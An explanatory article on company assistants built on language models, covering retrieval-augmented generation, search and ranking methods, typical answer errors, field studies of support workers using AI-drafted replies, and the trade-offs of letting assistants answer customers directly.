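# Company Assistants Built on Language Models: Customer Support, Product Questions and Internal Documentation

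## What company assistants are and how they produce an answer

A company assistant is a chat system that uses the company's own data to answer questions from customers or employees. It runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. This lets it reply fluently to a question, but the facts in the reply have to come from the company's help articles, product catalogues, policies, old support tickets or engineering records. The documents and records that an assistant may search are called its knowledge base.

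Customer support is the most familiar setting. A customer of an online shop writes, "My headphones arrived 20 days ago. Can I still return them for a refund?", and the assistant replies in place of a support worker. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of this kind that draws on help articles, learning content and product documentation, and serves customers in more than 36 languages.

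Shoppers use assistants on product pages to ask about the goods. Amazon gives the example "What's the material of the backpack?" for Rufus, its shopping assistant, which drew its answers from listing details, customer reviews and other shoppers' replies. Amazon says Rufus helped more than 300 million customers in 2025. In May 2026, the company merged it into a broader assistant, Alexa for Shopping.

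Employees ask company assistants about the company itself. The simplest example in OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* is "How do I file an expense report?" This October 2025 announcement describes a feature that searches a firm's Slack messages, SharePoint and Google Drive files, and GitHub code. The feature reads only what the person asking may already view. It has since become a plugin, according to OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*. Some firms build their own assistants. At the financial data company Bloomberg, 55 people in roles such as operations, legal and support put about 4,000 questions to a trial assistant in a month, according to *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

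A language model on its own cannot answer such questions reliably, because its training data leave out the company's private records and stop at a fixed date. Claude Fable 5's training data end in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Its successor's end in June 2026, although Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives September 1 as the release date. If the shop changed its refund rule in July, the change is in neither model's training data. A model may still give a confident answer based on the thousands of other shops' returns policies in its training data. A company could train the model further on its own documents, but LinkedIn's team decided against this because support knowledge changes too quickly for retraining to keep up.

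### From the refund question to an answer with citations

The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first finds relevant text in the knowledge base and the model then writes its answer from that text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the steps as they are commonly carried out today.

Before any customer writes, software extracts the text from the company's files and splits it into passages, often called chunks. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The embeddings are stored in a database that serves as an index. One passage from the shop's returns policy reads: "Customers can return unused items within 14 days of delivery for a full refund.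 After that, the shop may offer store credit."

When the question about the headphones arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers, and the system looks for the passages whose numbers are most similar. A common way to measure similarity is to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the question came out as (0.9, 0.1), the refund passage as (0.8, 0.2) and a passage on delivery times as (0.1, 0.9). The refund passage would score 0.74 and the delivery passage 0.18. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the ranking works the same way. Many systems add a keyword search, and some let the language model choose what to look up (agentic search).

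The system now assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives. It contains standing instructions (for instance, to answer only from the supplied passages and to cite them), the few highest-scoring passages, and the customer's question. The model then replies that the shop gives refunds for 14 days after delivery, so it is too late to refund the headphones, but that the shop may offer store credit. A link to the returns policy follows. Weber points out that in this basic form the model plays no part in the search. If the search returns the wrong passages, the model cannot look for better ones.

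The model writes citations just as it writes the rest of the answer, so a link does not prove that a source supports the claim. In Bloomberg's trial, the assistant gave plausible web addresses that the search had never returned. It also cited real documents that did not contain the claim. Kabra and colleagues later tested two older open-weight models on about 500 questions from the trial. With only an instruction to cite sources, the larger model cited at least one page from outside the search results in 18% of its answers, and the smaller model did so in 31%. The team reduced this to zero with a simple check. The model first copies out passages to use, ordinary code compares them with the source documents in runs of five words, and a second call to the model writes the answer from the passages that pass.

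Chatbots are much older than these assistants. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, looked for keywords in a message and returned a prepared response, and many later company chatbots led customers through a tree of prewritten messages. A scripted chatbot can answer the refund question only if someone anticipated it, but an employee wrote the answer the customer reads. An assistant that uses RAG can handle wordings and combinations that nobody anticipated, but it writes a new sentence each time, and usually no employee has read that sentence before the customer does.

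Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method and its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and joined a retriever, which finds passages, to a generator, which writes text. If x is the question, y an answer and z a passage, one version of their system estimates the probability of an answer as

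p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the best few passages. The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage, and the second is the probability that the generator writes this answer when it has that passage to work from. An answer does well if highly ranked passages lead to it. Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever's question encoder and the generator together on pairs of questions and answers. Company assistants now mostly take both parts ready-made and put all the passages into a single prompt.

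In the 2020 paper, Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named the 2018 leader in 68% of cases when its index was the 2018 Wikipedia, but in only 4% when its index was the 2016 Wikipedia. A company can therefore update its assistant by replacing documents, without retraining anything, but an assistant whose documents are out of date will mostly give outdated answers.

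### Grounded answers and correct answers

An answer is grounded if the retrieved text supports every claim in it, and correct if it is true of the company's products and rules at the time of the question. Suppose the shop ended its 30-day refund policy at the end of last year, but the old policy page is still in the knowledge base. The search finds that page, and the assistant tells the customer that the headphones qualify because the shop accepts returns for 30 days. The answer is fully grounded in a real company document, which it cites, but it is wrong because the policy has changed. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) also points out that a model's text can be grounded in the data it received and still be factually incorrect.

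A system can also answer correctly when no retrieved passage contains the answer. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues did so in 11.8% of such cases, presumably by using what the generator had learned in training. This is awkward for a company, because nobody can use the retrieved text to tell such an answer from a guess.

The difference between groundedness and correctness affects how one should read published error rates. Wang and colleagues tested a basic RAG system on 100 past support conversations, running each one several times, and used a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) to look for claims that the retrieved articles did not support. It found them in 5.3% of answers. LinkedIn's full assistant, which had stricter rules about relying on the retrieved articles, reduced the figure to below 0.1%. That is a large improvement in groundedness,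 but the test compares an answer only with the retrieved articles. If one of those articles is out of date, an answer that repeats its error passes. Checking correctness requires a person who knows the current rules or an up-to-date record of them.

### Five ways an answer goes wrong

The most detailed count of RAG errors comes from Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They built a system like those companies use and gave it 3,108 English questions about documents from fields such as finance, law and medicine. It got 832 of them wrong, and a program that uses a language model sorted the errors into 16 types. The sorting is rough, since the program and human annotators agreed on which step had failed in only 58% of the cases they both examined. Of 377 errors, the humans attributed 161 to the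 search, while the program attributed 127 to it. Leung and colleagues also left out faults in the documents, so their counts exclude errors caused by outdated or contradictory text, which may be a large share of the problems in a company.

The search may not find the right passage. For example, a returns policy might have a section headed "Headphones and speakers", which the splitting software cuts just below the heading. The next passage begins "These items can go back within 14 days" and never mentions headphones. It scores poorly, passages about headphone warranties take its place in the prompt, and the assistant tells the customer about the two-year warranty. Leung and colleagues saw this happen with a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", and the retriever missed it. By their program's count, missed passages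 caused 229 of the 832 errors and cuts in the wrong place caused another 207, which together make up just over half.

The search may also find an outdated passage, as with last year's 30 days. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about a company's internal knowledge, includes questions of this type because a system that retrieves only the superseded document will report old information as fact. The old page may not look wrong. It answers exactly the question the customer asked, and it may be better written than the new one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated text can even cause a model to get questions wrong that it would have answered correctly without it.

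Sometimes the prompt contains two passages that disagree. If the old policy gives 30 days and the new one gives 14, the model has to pick one or, worse, blend them into "between 14 and 30 days". The similarity score doesn't help, because both passages can match the question equally well. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a note that a service runs on port 8000 and a later note that it runs on port 8080. It also reports that contradictory statements were on average closer to the original than rewordings were, since changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. Two passages can also conflict when neither is old, for example if the returns policy gives 14 days and a page about the shop's loyalty programme promises members 30.

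The information may also be missing altogether. For example, the customer adds that the box is open, and no document covers opened headphones. The retrieved text is then an insufficient context, and the assistant should abstain by saying that the answer is not available, or pass the conversation to a person. It may instead give the rule that most other shops have. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), which describes a customer-service system in production, identifies invented and over-general replies as the danger when the evidence is incomplete. A model can also treat missing information as a "no". Leung and colleagues asked how much money a company had raised in December 2018; the passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. The model cannot distinguish missing information from a failed search, since in both cases the prompt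 lacks the answer. The company can fix a failed search by working on the search, but a gap in the policy needs somebody to decide what the rule is and write it down.

Finally, the model can be given the right passage and still misread or overstate it. For example, a returns policy says that after 14 days the shop "may offer store credit", but the assistant promises store credit, or counts the 14 days from the order instead of the delivery. Leung and colleagues' program classified 178 errors as misreading and only 34 as invented content, although public discussion of language models focuses mostly on invention. In one case the system had to report the sentences of two defendants. It gave the first correctly, but for the second it gave only a right of appeal within 30 days, when the court had imposed five years. Errors like these are hard for a customer to catch, because the link leads to the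 right page and most of the words in the answer appear there.

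## Choosing between helping support staff and answering customers directly

A company must decide whether its assistant answers customers directly or drafts replies for support workers to send, edit or ignore. A support worker who knows the returns policy can catch errors that a customer would miss, such as a mistaken promise of store credit.

An assistant that drafts replies for support workers saves part of the time they spend on each conversation, mostly on working out the problem, finding the rule and typing, but the company still needs a worker for every conversation. An assistant that answers customers directly can save all of that time, and it works at night and in the busiest week of the year. If it fails, the customer may contact a support worker anyway, and the company saves nothing. The customer may also believe a wrong answer and act on it.

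Suppose the assistant takes its answer about the headphones from last year's refund policy. If the answer is a draft for support staff, a worker who knows about the new 14-day rule can correct it before the customer sees it, though a new worker may well send it unchanged. If the assistant answers directly, every customer who asks may get the same wrong answer until somebody complains or an employee notices the outdated page.

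A company can also combine the two designs. On Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, customers with a problem first use a chatbot that offers solutions from a fixed list. If that fails, they can contact a support worker, and Alibaba has given those workers an assistant that drafts replies.

### What drafting saves

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the first large field study of drafting replies for support staff. The study covered 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a company that sells business software to small American firms. Chats took about 40 minutes on average, much of it spent diagnosing the problem. The assistant suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. It ran on GPT-3, a very early language model, which the vendor had trained further on the company's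 past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether a top worker had handled them.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because it had few training sessions and a limited number of licences. Members of the same team therefore got it in different months. This allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to compare the change in a worker's results after getting the tool with the change over the same months among workers who did not have it. They used the equation

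y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

where y_it is the result of worker i in month t, such as the number of problems resolved per hour. The term δ_t captures whatever affected everybody that month (tax season, for example), α_i is the worker's usual level, X_it is the worker's time in the job, and ε_it is what remains unexplained. AI_it is 1 if the worker has the tool that month and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of having it.

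With the tool, workers resolved an estimated 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% rise from 1.97. Without adjusting for workers' usual output and time in the job, the estimate was 24%, partly because the workers who got the tool were already faster than the rest. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed. Managers chose who got the tool first, which could have distorted the result. But in a small earlier pilot that assigned the tool at random, the 22 workers who received it made similar gains relative to colleagues without it.

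The assistant mainly helped less skilled and newer workers. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience did as well with the tool as workers with more than six months' experience did without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passes on what the best workers do. Those workers have little to learn from it, and it may distract them or lead them to accept a quick suggestion when they could have written a better one. Workers kept part of the gain even when the software broke down and offered no suggestions.

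Alibaba ran a much larger randomized test, described in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), with 5,940 Taobao support workers who had less than a year in the job. For four weeks in January and February 2024, a random 2,895 of them had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen language models. At the start of a chat, it wrote a line on what the problem seemed to be and another proposing a solution. The worker could send the text with one click, edit it first or ignore it. The data cover about 2.56 million chats, including a four-week period before the test.

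Workers often ignored the drafts. On an average day, a worker with access used them in 29% of chats, and 18% of these workers never used them. Ni and colleagues therefore estimated two effects. The effect of access is the difference between workers with the tool and workers without it. The effect of use attributes that whole difference to the chats in which workers used a draft. In the speed estimates, access raised use by 25.4 percentage points and cut the time needed to identify a problem by 8.2%. Dividing 8.2 by 0.254 gives the estimated effect of using drafts in every chat, a reduction of about 32%. This estimate is valid only if the tool has no effect on workers who ignore it. Ni and colleagues found no significant change in the results of workers who never used it.

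| Measure | Average in the data | Effect of access | Effect of using drafts in every chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.49 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 34% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Same customer, same problem within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

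(The time effects are the paper's readings of estimates on a logarithmic scale. An exact conversion turns 32.3% into about 28%, and hardly changes the small ones.)

The assistant noticeably sped up the first half-minute of a chat but shortened the whole chat by only about five seconds. Taobao workers spend much of a chat getting a seller or another system to approve a solution, and a better draft doesn't shorten that wait. At the software company, diagnosis took up much of the chat, so help with diagnosis saved minutes. A company can estimate how much time it would save by looking at how long each part of its chats takes.

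Customers were a little happier, but they came back with the same problem just as often. The estimated effect of access to the assistant is precise enough to rule out a change in repeat contacts of much more than half a percentage point. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what workers may offer stayed the same. If the policy allows no refund after 14 days, the assistant can help a worker explain this faster and more politely, which may earn a better rating, but the customer still doesn't get a refund.

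Companies sometimes report much larger savings than these. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes tools that help the cosmetics company's advisers and also answer shoppers. An adviser used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now types a request. That saving comes from software operating other software, which neither experiment tested. A before-and-after figure also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

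### Why the best workers did worse

Ni and colleagues divided the Taobao workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the test. The table shows how access affected each fifth.

| Workers by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a draft | Customer rating | Length of chat | Same problem within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | −5.9% | no clear change |
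| Second fifth | 25% | +0.19 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Middle fifth | 22% | +0.08 | −2.3% | no clear change |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Top fifth | 18% | −0.28 | no clear change | +0.9 points |

The rating effects at the two ends are probably too large because of regression to the mean. Some workers land in the lowest fifth because they had an unlucky month, and their ratings would recover without any tool. Some in the top fifth had a lucky month and would fall back. Comparing workers with and without the tool inside the same fifth would remove the problem if the calculation included a separate change over time for each fifth's untreated workers, but the published tables list no such term. The average rating of the lowest fifth with the tool rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect is 0.81, which leaves none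 of the rise to be explained by recovery from an unlucky month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same problem in their own data and found that output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds alike, which luck alone would not produce.

The decline among the top-ranked staff is still worth taking seriously because it appears in both studies. At Alibaba it also appears in repeat contacts, which were not used to rank staff and so should be less affected by this problem.

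Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupts the way the best workers handle several chats at once. Taobao workers had on average 2.7 chats open when starting a new one. The researchers measured how long workers spent on other chats before returning to one they had just written in. For the top fifth of workers, using drafts in every chat would raise this time by an estimated 24% and slow replies by 9%. The delays came after the assistant had finished its part, while the worker was carrying out the solution and confirming it. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again within ten minutes also rose by 3.5 percentage points, with no clear increase in repeat contacts after that. This is consistent with customers waiting for a confirmation, giving up and starting a new chat.

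The researchers also considered whether the best workers received worse drafts or trusted the drafts too much. The assistant's diagnosis matched the category that the worker finally recorded about as often for the best workers as for the weakest, and the best workers used the drafts less than half as often as the lowest fifth did. The account of disrupted work fits better, though it is far from proved. Nobody assigned workers at random to switch between chats, and the 24% estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. About half of the top workers' switches led to a chat that was just opening, but the same was true of the middle fifths, so this is little evidence that the drafts drew the top workers there.

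A company can reasonably make drafts optional for its experienced workers and compare their repeat contacts before and after the change. Measuring speed alone would hide the problem, because the top fifth of workers also identified customers' issues faster with the tool.

### Whether support workers catch bad drafts

The main argument for drafting is that a person checks each answer. The Alibaba records suggest that this check is weaker than it sounds. When workers used a draft, they sent it unchanged in about four chats out of five. To see whether workers rejected bad drafts, Ni and colleagues compared acceptance rates for drafts whose diagnosis matched the category the worker recorded at the end of the chat with rates for drafts whose diagnosis did not. The lowest fifth of workers accepted 40% of the matching drafts and 37% of the others, while the top fifth accepted 20% and 16%. The lowest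 fifth took an average of 7.7 seconds to accept or reject a draft, and the top fifth took 6.4 seconds.

A mismatch is not always an error, because the researchers sorted the drafts by keywords, and a harmless line such as "How may I help you?" often counted as a mismatch. Workers may also have caught the few drafts that would have done real damage. But if they had been checking closely, the gap would probably have been wider than three or four percentage points.

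New workers use the assistant's drafts most and gain the most from them, because the drafts contain rules they have not yet learned. For the same reason, they cannot tell when a rule in a draft is out of date. A company that relies on workers to check drafts has to make checking easy, for instance by showing the source passage and its date beside the draft, and should occasionally measure how many wrong drafts reach customers.

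### What happened when companies let AI answer

Evidence on answering customers directly is weaker. Online retailers have run randomized experiments with assistants that talk to shoppers, but mainly to measure sales. For support questions, much of the public evidence comes from companies' announcements.

The most famous case is the Swedish payments company Klarna. In early 2024, OpenAI, which supplies Klarna's models, reported that in its first month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers were as satisfied as with support workers, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and the time customers needed to resolve an issue had dropped from 11 minutes to less than 2. These before-and-after figures come from the companies that sold and bought the product. If the assistant answered mostly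 easy questions and support workers kept the hard ones, part of the drop in resolution time would be due to the easier questions.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight in organizing its customer service. According to Fortune (2025), he told Bloomberg that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna began recruiting remote support workers so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant. A spokesperson told Fortune that "we're very much still AI-first", and CX Dive, a trade publication, reported that the chatbot was still handling two-thirds of inquiries. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that Siemiatkowski hoped the new recruits would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced workers the company was using.

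Siemiatkowski told investors that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). Klarna's accounts allow a rough check on such figures. The company spent $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026), but revenue grew by 27%, so this cost fell from about 6.2% of revenue to 5.6%. The item covers more than chat support, so it can't be used to work out how much of the saving came from the assistant. Klarna has not published comparable figures on how many of the assistant's answers are correct.

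In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its incoming phone line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying call volumes were rising, and took the case to the workplace tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The bank reversed its decision on August 21. In a statement carried by the Cootamundra Herald, it said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologized to the employees and let them stay, move to another job or leave.

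According to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, the bot's job was to sort incoming calls. The case therefore provides little evidence about how well a language model answers questions, but it shows how a company can misjudge the saving. The number of avoided calls is a poor measure of how much work a bot saves. If a bot takes 2,000 two-minute calls a week off a bank's phone line, it saves about 67 hours of talking, or roughly two full-time jobs. Even that saving can disappear if the remaining calls become longer or other calls increase.

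Large staff cuts remain the exception. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research company Gartner. Only 21% said their organizations had reduced support staff because of AI, and those organizations cut 16.7% of the workforce on average over 18 months. Of all the leaders, 7% said they had rehired people after earlier cuts, and another 11% planned to. Hiring freezes were more common than forced cuts, at 45% against 20%. The survey did not measure how many companies let an assistant answer customers, which a company can do while keeping its staff for harder questions.

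Customers' impatience with chatbots also limits how much a company can save by having AI answer them directly. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults, more than half of whom admitted trying to get around a chatbot. Only 13.6% trusted AI with complex service requests, but 85% said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, which sells AI for customer service, commissioned the poll, so its results deserve some suspicion, especially the 85% figure. Still, the answers suggest that many people object more to being stuck with a bot that cannot help than to the bot itself.

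### Choosing for each kind of question

The choice is easier for one kind of question at a time than for a whole support department. A simple calculation helps. Let w be the cost of a worker's time for one answer, p the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a worker would catch, and c the average cost of an error that reaches the customer. Direct answering saves w on each question but lets through errors that cost p · d · c on average. It is therefore cheaper when

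w > p · d · c

Suppose a worker's time costs $2 per answer, the assistant is wrong in 2% of cases, and a worker would catch half of the errors. Letting the assistant answer customers directly is then cheaper as long as an error costs less than $200. A wrong delivery date usually leads to a second message and some annoyance, so the assistant can answer that question itself. But wrongly telling a customer that an insurance policy covers an operation can cost thousands of dollars, so a worker should check that answer first.

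This calculation treats every loss as money that the company can pay back, but some errors cannot be undone. The assistant can correct a wrong delivery date, but the company cannot restore a customer's photos if the assistant recommends a device reset that deletes them. A wrong answer can also cause a customer to miss a legal deadline or throw away packaging that the shop requires for a return. A worker should approve answers to such questions even when errors are rare. The assistant can still handle the harmless part itself, for example by explaining how refunds work and leaving a worker to approve the refund.

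How often the rules change matters because p is not constant. An assistant can answer refund questions well for a year, but if the refund period then drops from 30 days to 14 and the old page is still in the knowledge base, it can be wrong for every customer who asks between day 15 and day 30. With p at 100% for those customers and the other figures unchanged, the limit drops from $200 to $4. Questions about prices, promotions and temporary delivery problems need either a quick and reliable way to update the knowledge base or a worker who knows the current situation. When a rule changes, a company can also go back to having the assistant draft replies for staff on the affected questions until somebody has tested the new answers.

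Drafting only helps if the worker can check the answer, which is what d stands for. A worker who can see the order and the policy on the same screen can check a refund answer in seconds. A worker without engineering training has no good way to check whether two electrical parts are safe to connect, and will probably either send the draft or start again. Here d is close to zero, and drafting costs nearly as much as before but does little to protect the customer. That question should go to an engineer, or to a page that an engineer has approved.

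A company that is unsure of these numbers can measure them by starting with drafting. Edits show which kinds of drafts workers reject, but workers at Alibaba accepted mismatched drafts almost as readily as matching ones, so a lack of edits is poor evidence that a draft was correct. Someone who knows the rules has to review a random sample, including drafts that workers sent unchanged. If the drafts are good for delivery questions but not for refund exceptions, the assistant can start answering delivery questions directly while workers keep handling refund exceptions. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst whom Gibson interviewed, advises treating staff cuts as a result of proven and sustained performance. By that standard, a company should decide about jobs only after the assistant has handled real questions long enough to show how many customers still need a person.

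## Preparing documents and finding the right passage

An assistant needs the right passage in its prompt, whether it drafts replies for support workers or answers customers directly. At a software conference in 2026, Lan Chu of the Dutch bank Rabobank described an internal assistant that searches 10,000 documents for more than 300 users. Most failures in such systems come from indexing and retrieval, not the language model, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, an interview study from 2025, also found that preparing the data was one of companies' main challenges.

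### Preparing the knowledge base

The company first decides which documents the assistant may use for which questions, because the similarity scores used to find passages don't show which document has authority. An online shop may describe its refund rule in a returns policy, a list of frequently asked questions, training slides and thousands of support tickets, but only the returns policy sets the rule. The slides may repeat last year's version, and a ticket records what one worker did for one customer, perhaps as a favour. Tickets can still help with technical faults that nobody has written up.

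Each document also needs an owner, a named person who keeps it correct. When the shop changes its refund period, the owner edits the policy. When two documents conflict, their owners decide which one is right.

Software then extracts the text. This is easy for most web pages, but a scanned contract needs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into text. Tables need particular care. For example, a delivery table might have the columns "Standard" and "Express" and a row for Norway with 5 days and 2 days. Simple extraction may produce "Norway 5 days 2 days", which loses the column names. Writing out the row as "Norway: standard delivery 5 days, express delivery 2 days" is safer. Pictures can carry information too. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, used an image-reading model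 to write descriptions of the icons in BMW's car manuals.

The next step is to split the text into passages. *Engineering a Production RAG-Based Agent Platform* (Mukans and Barzdins, 2026) describes a commercial system that makes passages of 400 to 512 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 400 tokens are roughly 300 English words. The system cuts at the largest natural boundaries first, such as sections, and uses smaller ones only where a piece is still too long. Neighbouring passages overlap by 15%, so a sentence near a cut usually appears whole in at least one of them. The system also removes duplicates, including passages that repeat the same content in different words.

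A passage can be hard to understand outside its document, like the one that begins "These items can go back within 14 days" and never mentions headphones. Mukans and Barzdins' system has a language model write 50 to 100 tokens of context for each passage, which here might say that it comes from the section on headphones in the returns policy. The model also writes three to five questions that the passage could answer, and the system stores an embedding of each question, because a customer's question often resembles another question more than it resembles a sentence in a policy. The drawback is that preparing a document of 50 passages takes about 100 model calls.

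Software then attaches metadata to each passage, such as its title, product, country, language, owner, validity dates and access rights. The search can use some of these as filters. For example, a customer in Norway should get the Norwegian returns policy even if the Swedish one matches the question slightly better. Finally, the software builds the search index, and it has to repeat the work whenever a document changes.

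### Editing the documents

A company can also improve an assistant by rewriting the documents it uses. *Optimizing and Evaluating Enterprise Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Packowski, Halilovic and colleagues, 2024) describes assistants that answer questions about IBM's software. The team behind them had little control over the search service and language models, but it could change the documentation.

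In one experiment, the team built a simple RAG system and asked it 189 questions about the Earth from a public test set. When asked for the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, the system answered 180 parts per million instead of the correct 280. The source sentence contained both numbers, 180 for the deep ice ages and 280 for the warmer periods between them. After the sentence was edited to say that the warmer periods lasted "until the pre-industrial era", the system answered correctly. Small edits of this kind raised the share of correct answers to 100%.

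That figure doesn't predict how the system would do on new questions, because the editors knew which questions it had failed. But the experiment shows that an unclear sentence can cause errors that look like the model's fault. Fixing the sentence takes a few minutes, also helps human readers, and still helps after the company changes models. A better model might have produced the right number from the old sentence, but no model can reliably infer a rule that the writer left ambiguous.

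Based on its experience, the IBM team recommends that writers keep tables simple, explain pictures in words, introduce each list with a clear sentence, summarize long procedures and avoid nesting steps inside other steps. IBM's documentation consists of short, self-contained topics, so the assistant could give the model whole topics instead of passages. This avoids splitting text in the wrong place, but it works less well for a company whose returns policy is one section of a 60-page document.

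Good writing also depends on knowing what people ask. Packowski and colleagues give the example of a draft that explains what credentials are and why they matter, although users want to know where to find theirs. They suggest having a language model list the questions a draft answers and comparing the list with real users' questions.

Adding documents does not always improve the answers. In July, IBM's documentation covered 60% of the valid questions put to one assistant. The search found the right topic for 42% of all valid questions, and 32% received a helpful answer. Writers filled many of the gaps, and by December the documentation covered 75% of valid questions. But the search found the right topic for only 40%, and helpful answers fell to 27%. Among questions that the documentation covered, the search's success rate dropped from 70% to 53%, possibly because new topics push old ones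 out of the top results. The team had measured each step separately, so it could see that the search needed work rather than the writing.

### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword search looks for the question's own words. Its most common formula, BM25, gives a passage a higher score if it contains more of those words, if the words are rare in the knowledge base, and if the passage is short. For a question q and a passage d, the score is

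BM25(q, d) = Σ idf(t) · f(t, d) · (k + 1) / [f(t, d) + k · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)]

idf(t) = ln[1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5)]

The sum runs over the words t in the question. Here f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in passage d, |d| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length. N is the number of passages in the index, and n(t) is the number that contain t. The constant k, often 1.2, limits how much repetition of a word raises the score, and b, often 0.75, sets how much the passage's length affects the score.

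If 2,000 of 10,000 passages contain "return" and only three contain the error code "E47", the weights idf(t) are about 1.6 and 8.0, so a match on the error code counts five times as much. In a passage of average length, a word that appears once adds its weight to the score, and a word that appears three times adds 1.57 times its weight. However often the word appears, it can't add more than 2.2 times its weight.

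BM25 fails when the customer and the company use different words. A customer who wants to "send back my headset" may share no useful word with a policy on "returns of headphones". Embedding search handles this better because the two texts have similar meanings. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

where a · b is the score from the earlier example with two-number embeddings, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. Dividing by the lengths means that only the arrows' directions count. In that example, the refund passage has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the question, and the delivery passage 0.22.

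Embedding search, by contrast, can confuse texts that differ only in a code, so a question about error E47 may bring up the instructions for E74. Many companies therefore run both searches.

### Combining and reranking the results

The two scores cannot simply be added, because BM25 has no fixed maximum and cosine similarity never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists:

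score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

Suppose passage A comes 1st in the keyword search and 10th in the embedding search, and passage B comes 3rd in both. A scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, and B scores 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317, so B ranks higher. The constant 60 keeps the score gaps between neighbouring ranks small, which favours passages that both searches rank fairly high.

That can go wrong with codes and part numbers. If the only passage about error E47 comes first in the keyword search but is missing from the embedding results, it scores 0.0164. A passage that comes 60th in both lists scores 0.0167 and ranks above it. A company whose customers often ask about exact codes may need to give keyword search more weight.

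A reranker can correct some of these mistakes. An embedding model turns the question and the passage into numbers separately, while a reranker processes the two together and scores how well they match. This is too slow for a whole knowledge base, so the system reranks only the best results of the first search. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, reranked the top 20 results on two public collections, one about finance and one from a forum on English grammar. The average ranking score, which is out of 100 and rewards relevant results near the top, rose from 45.5 to 48.0.

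A common measure of search quality is recall@k, the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first k results:

recall@k = relevant passages in the top k / all relevant passages

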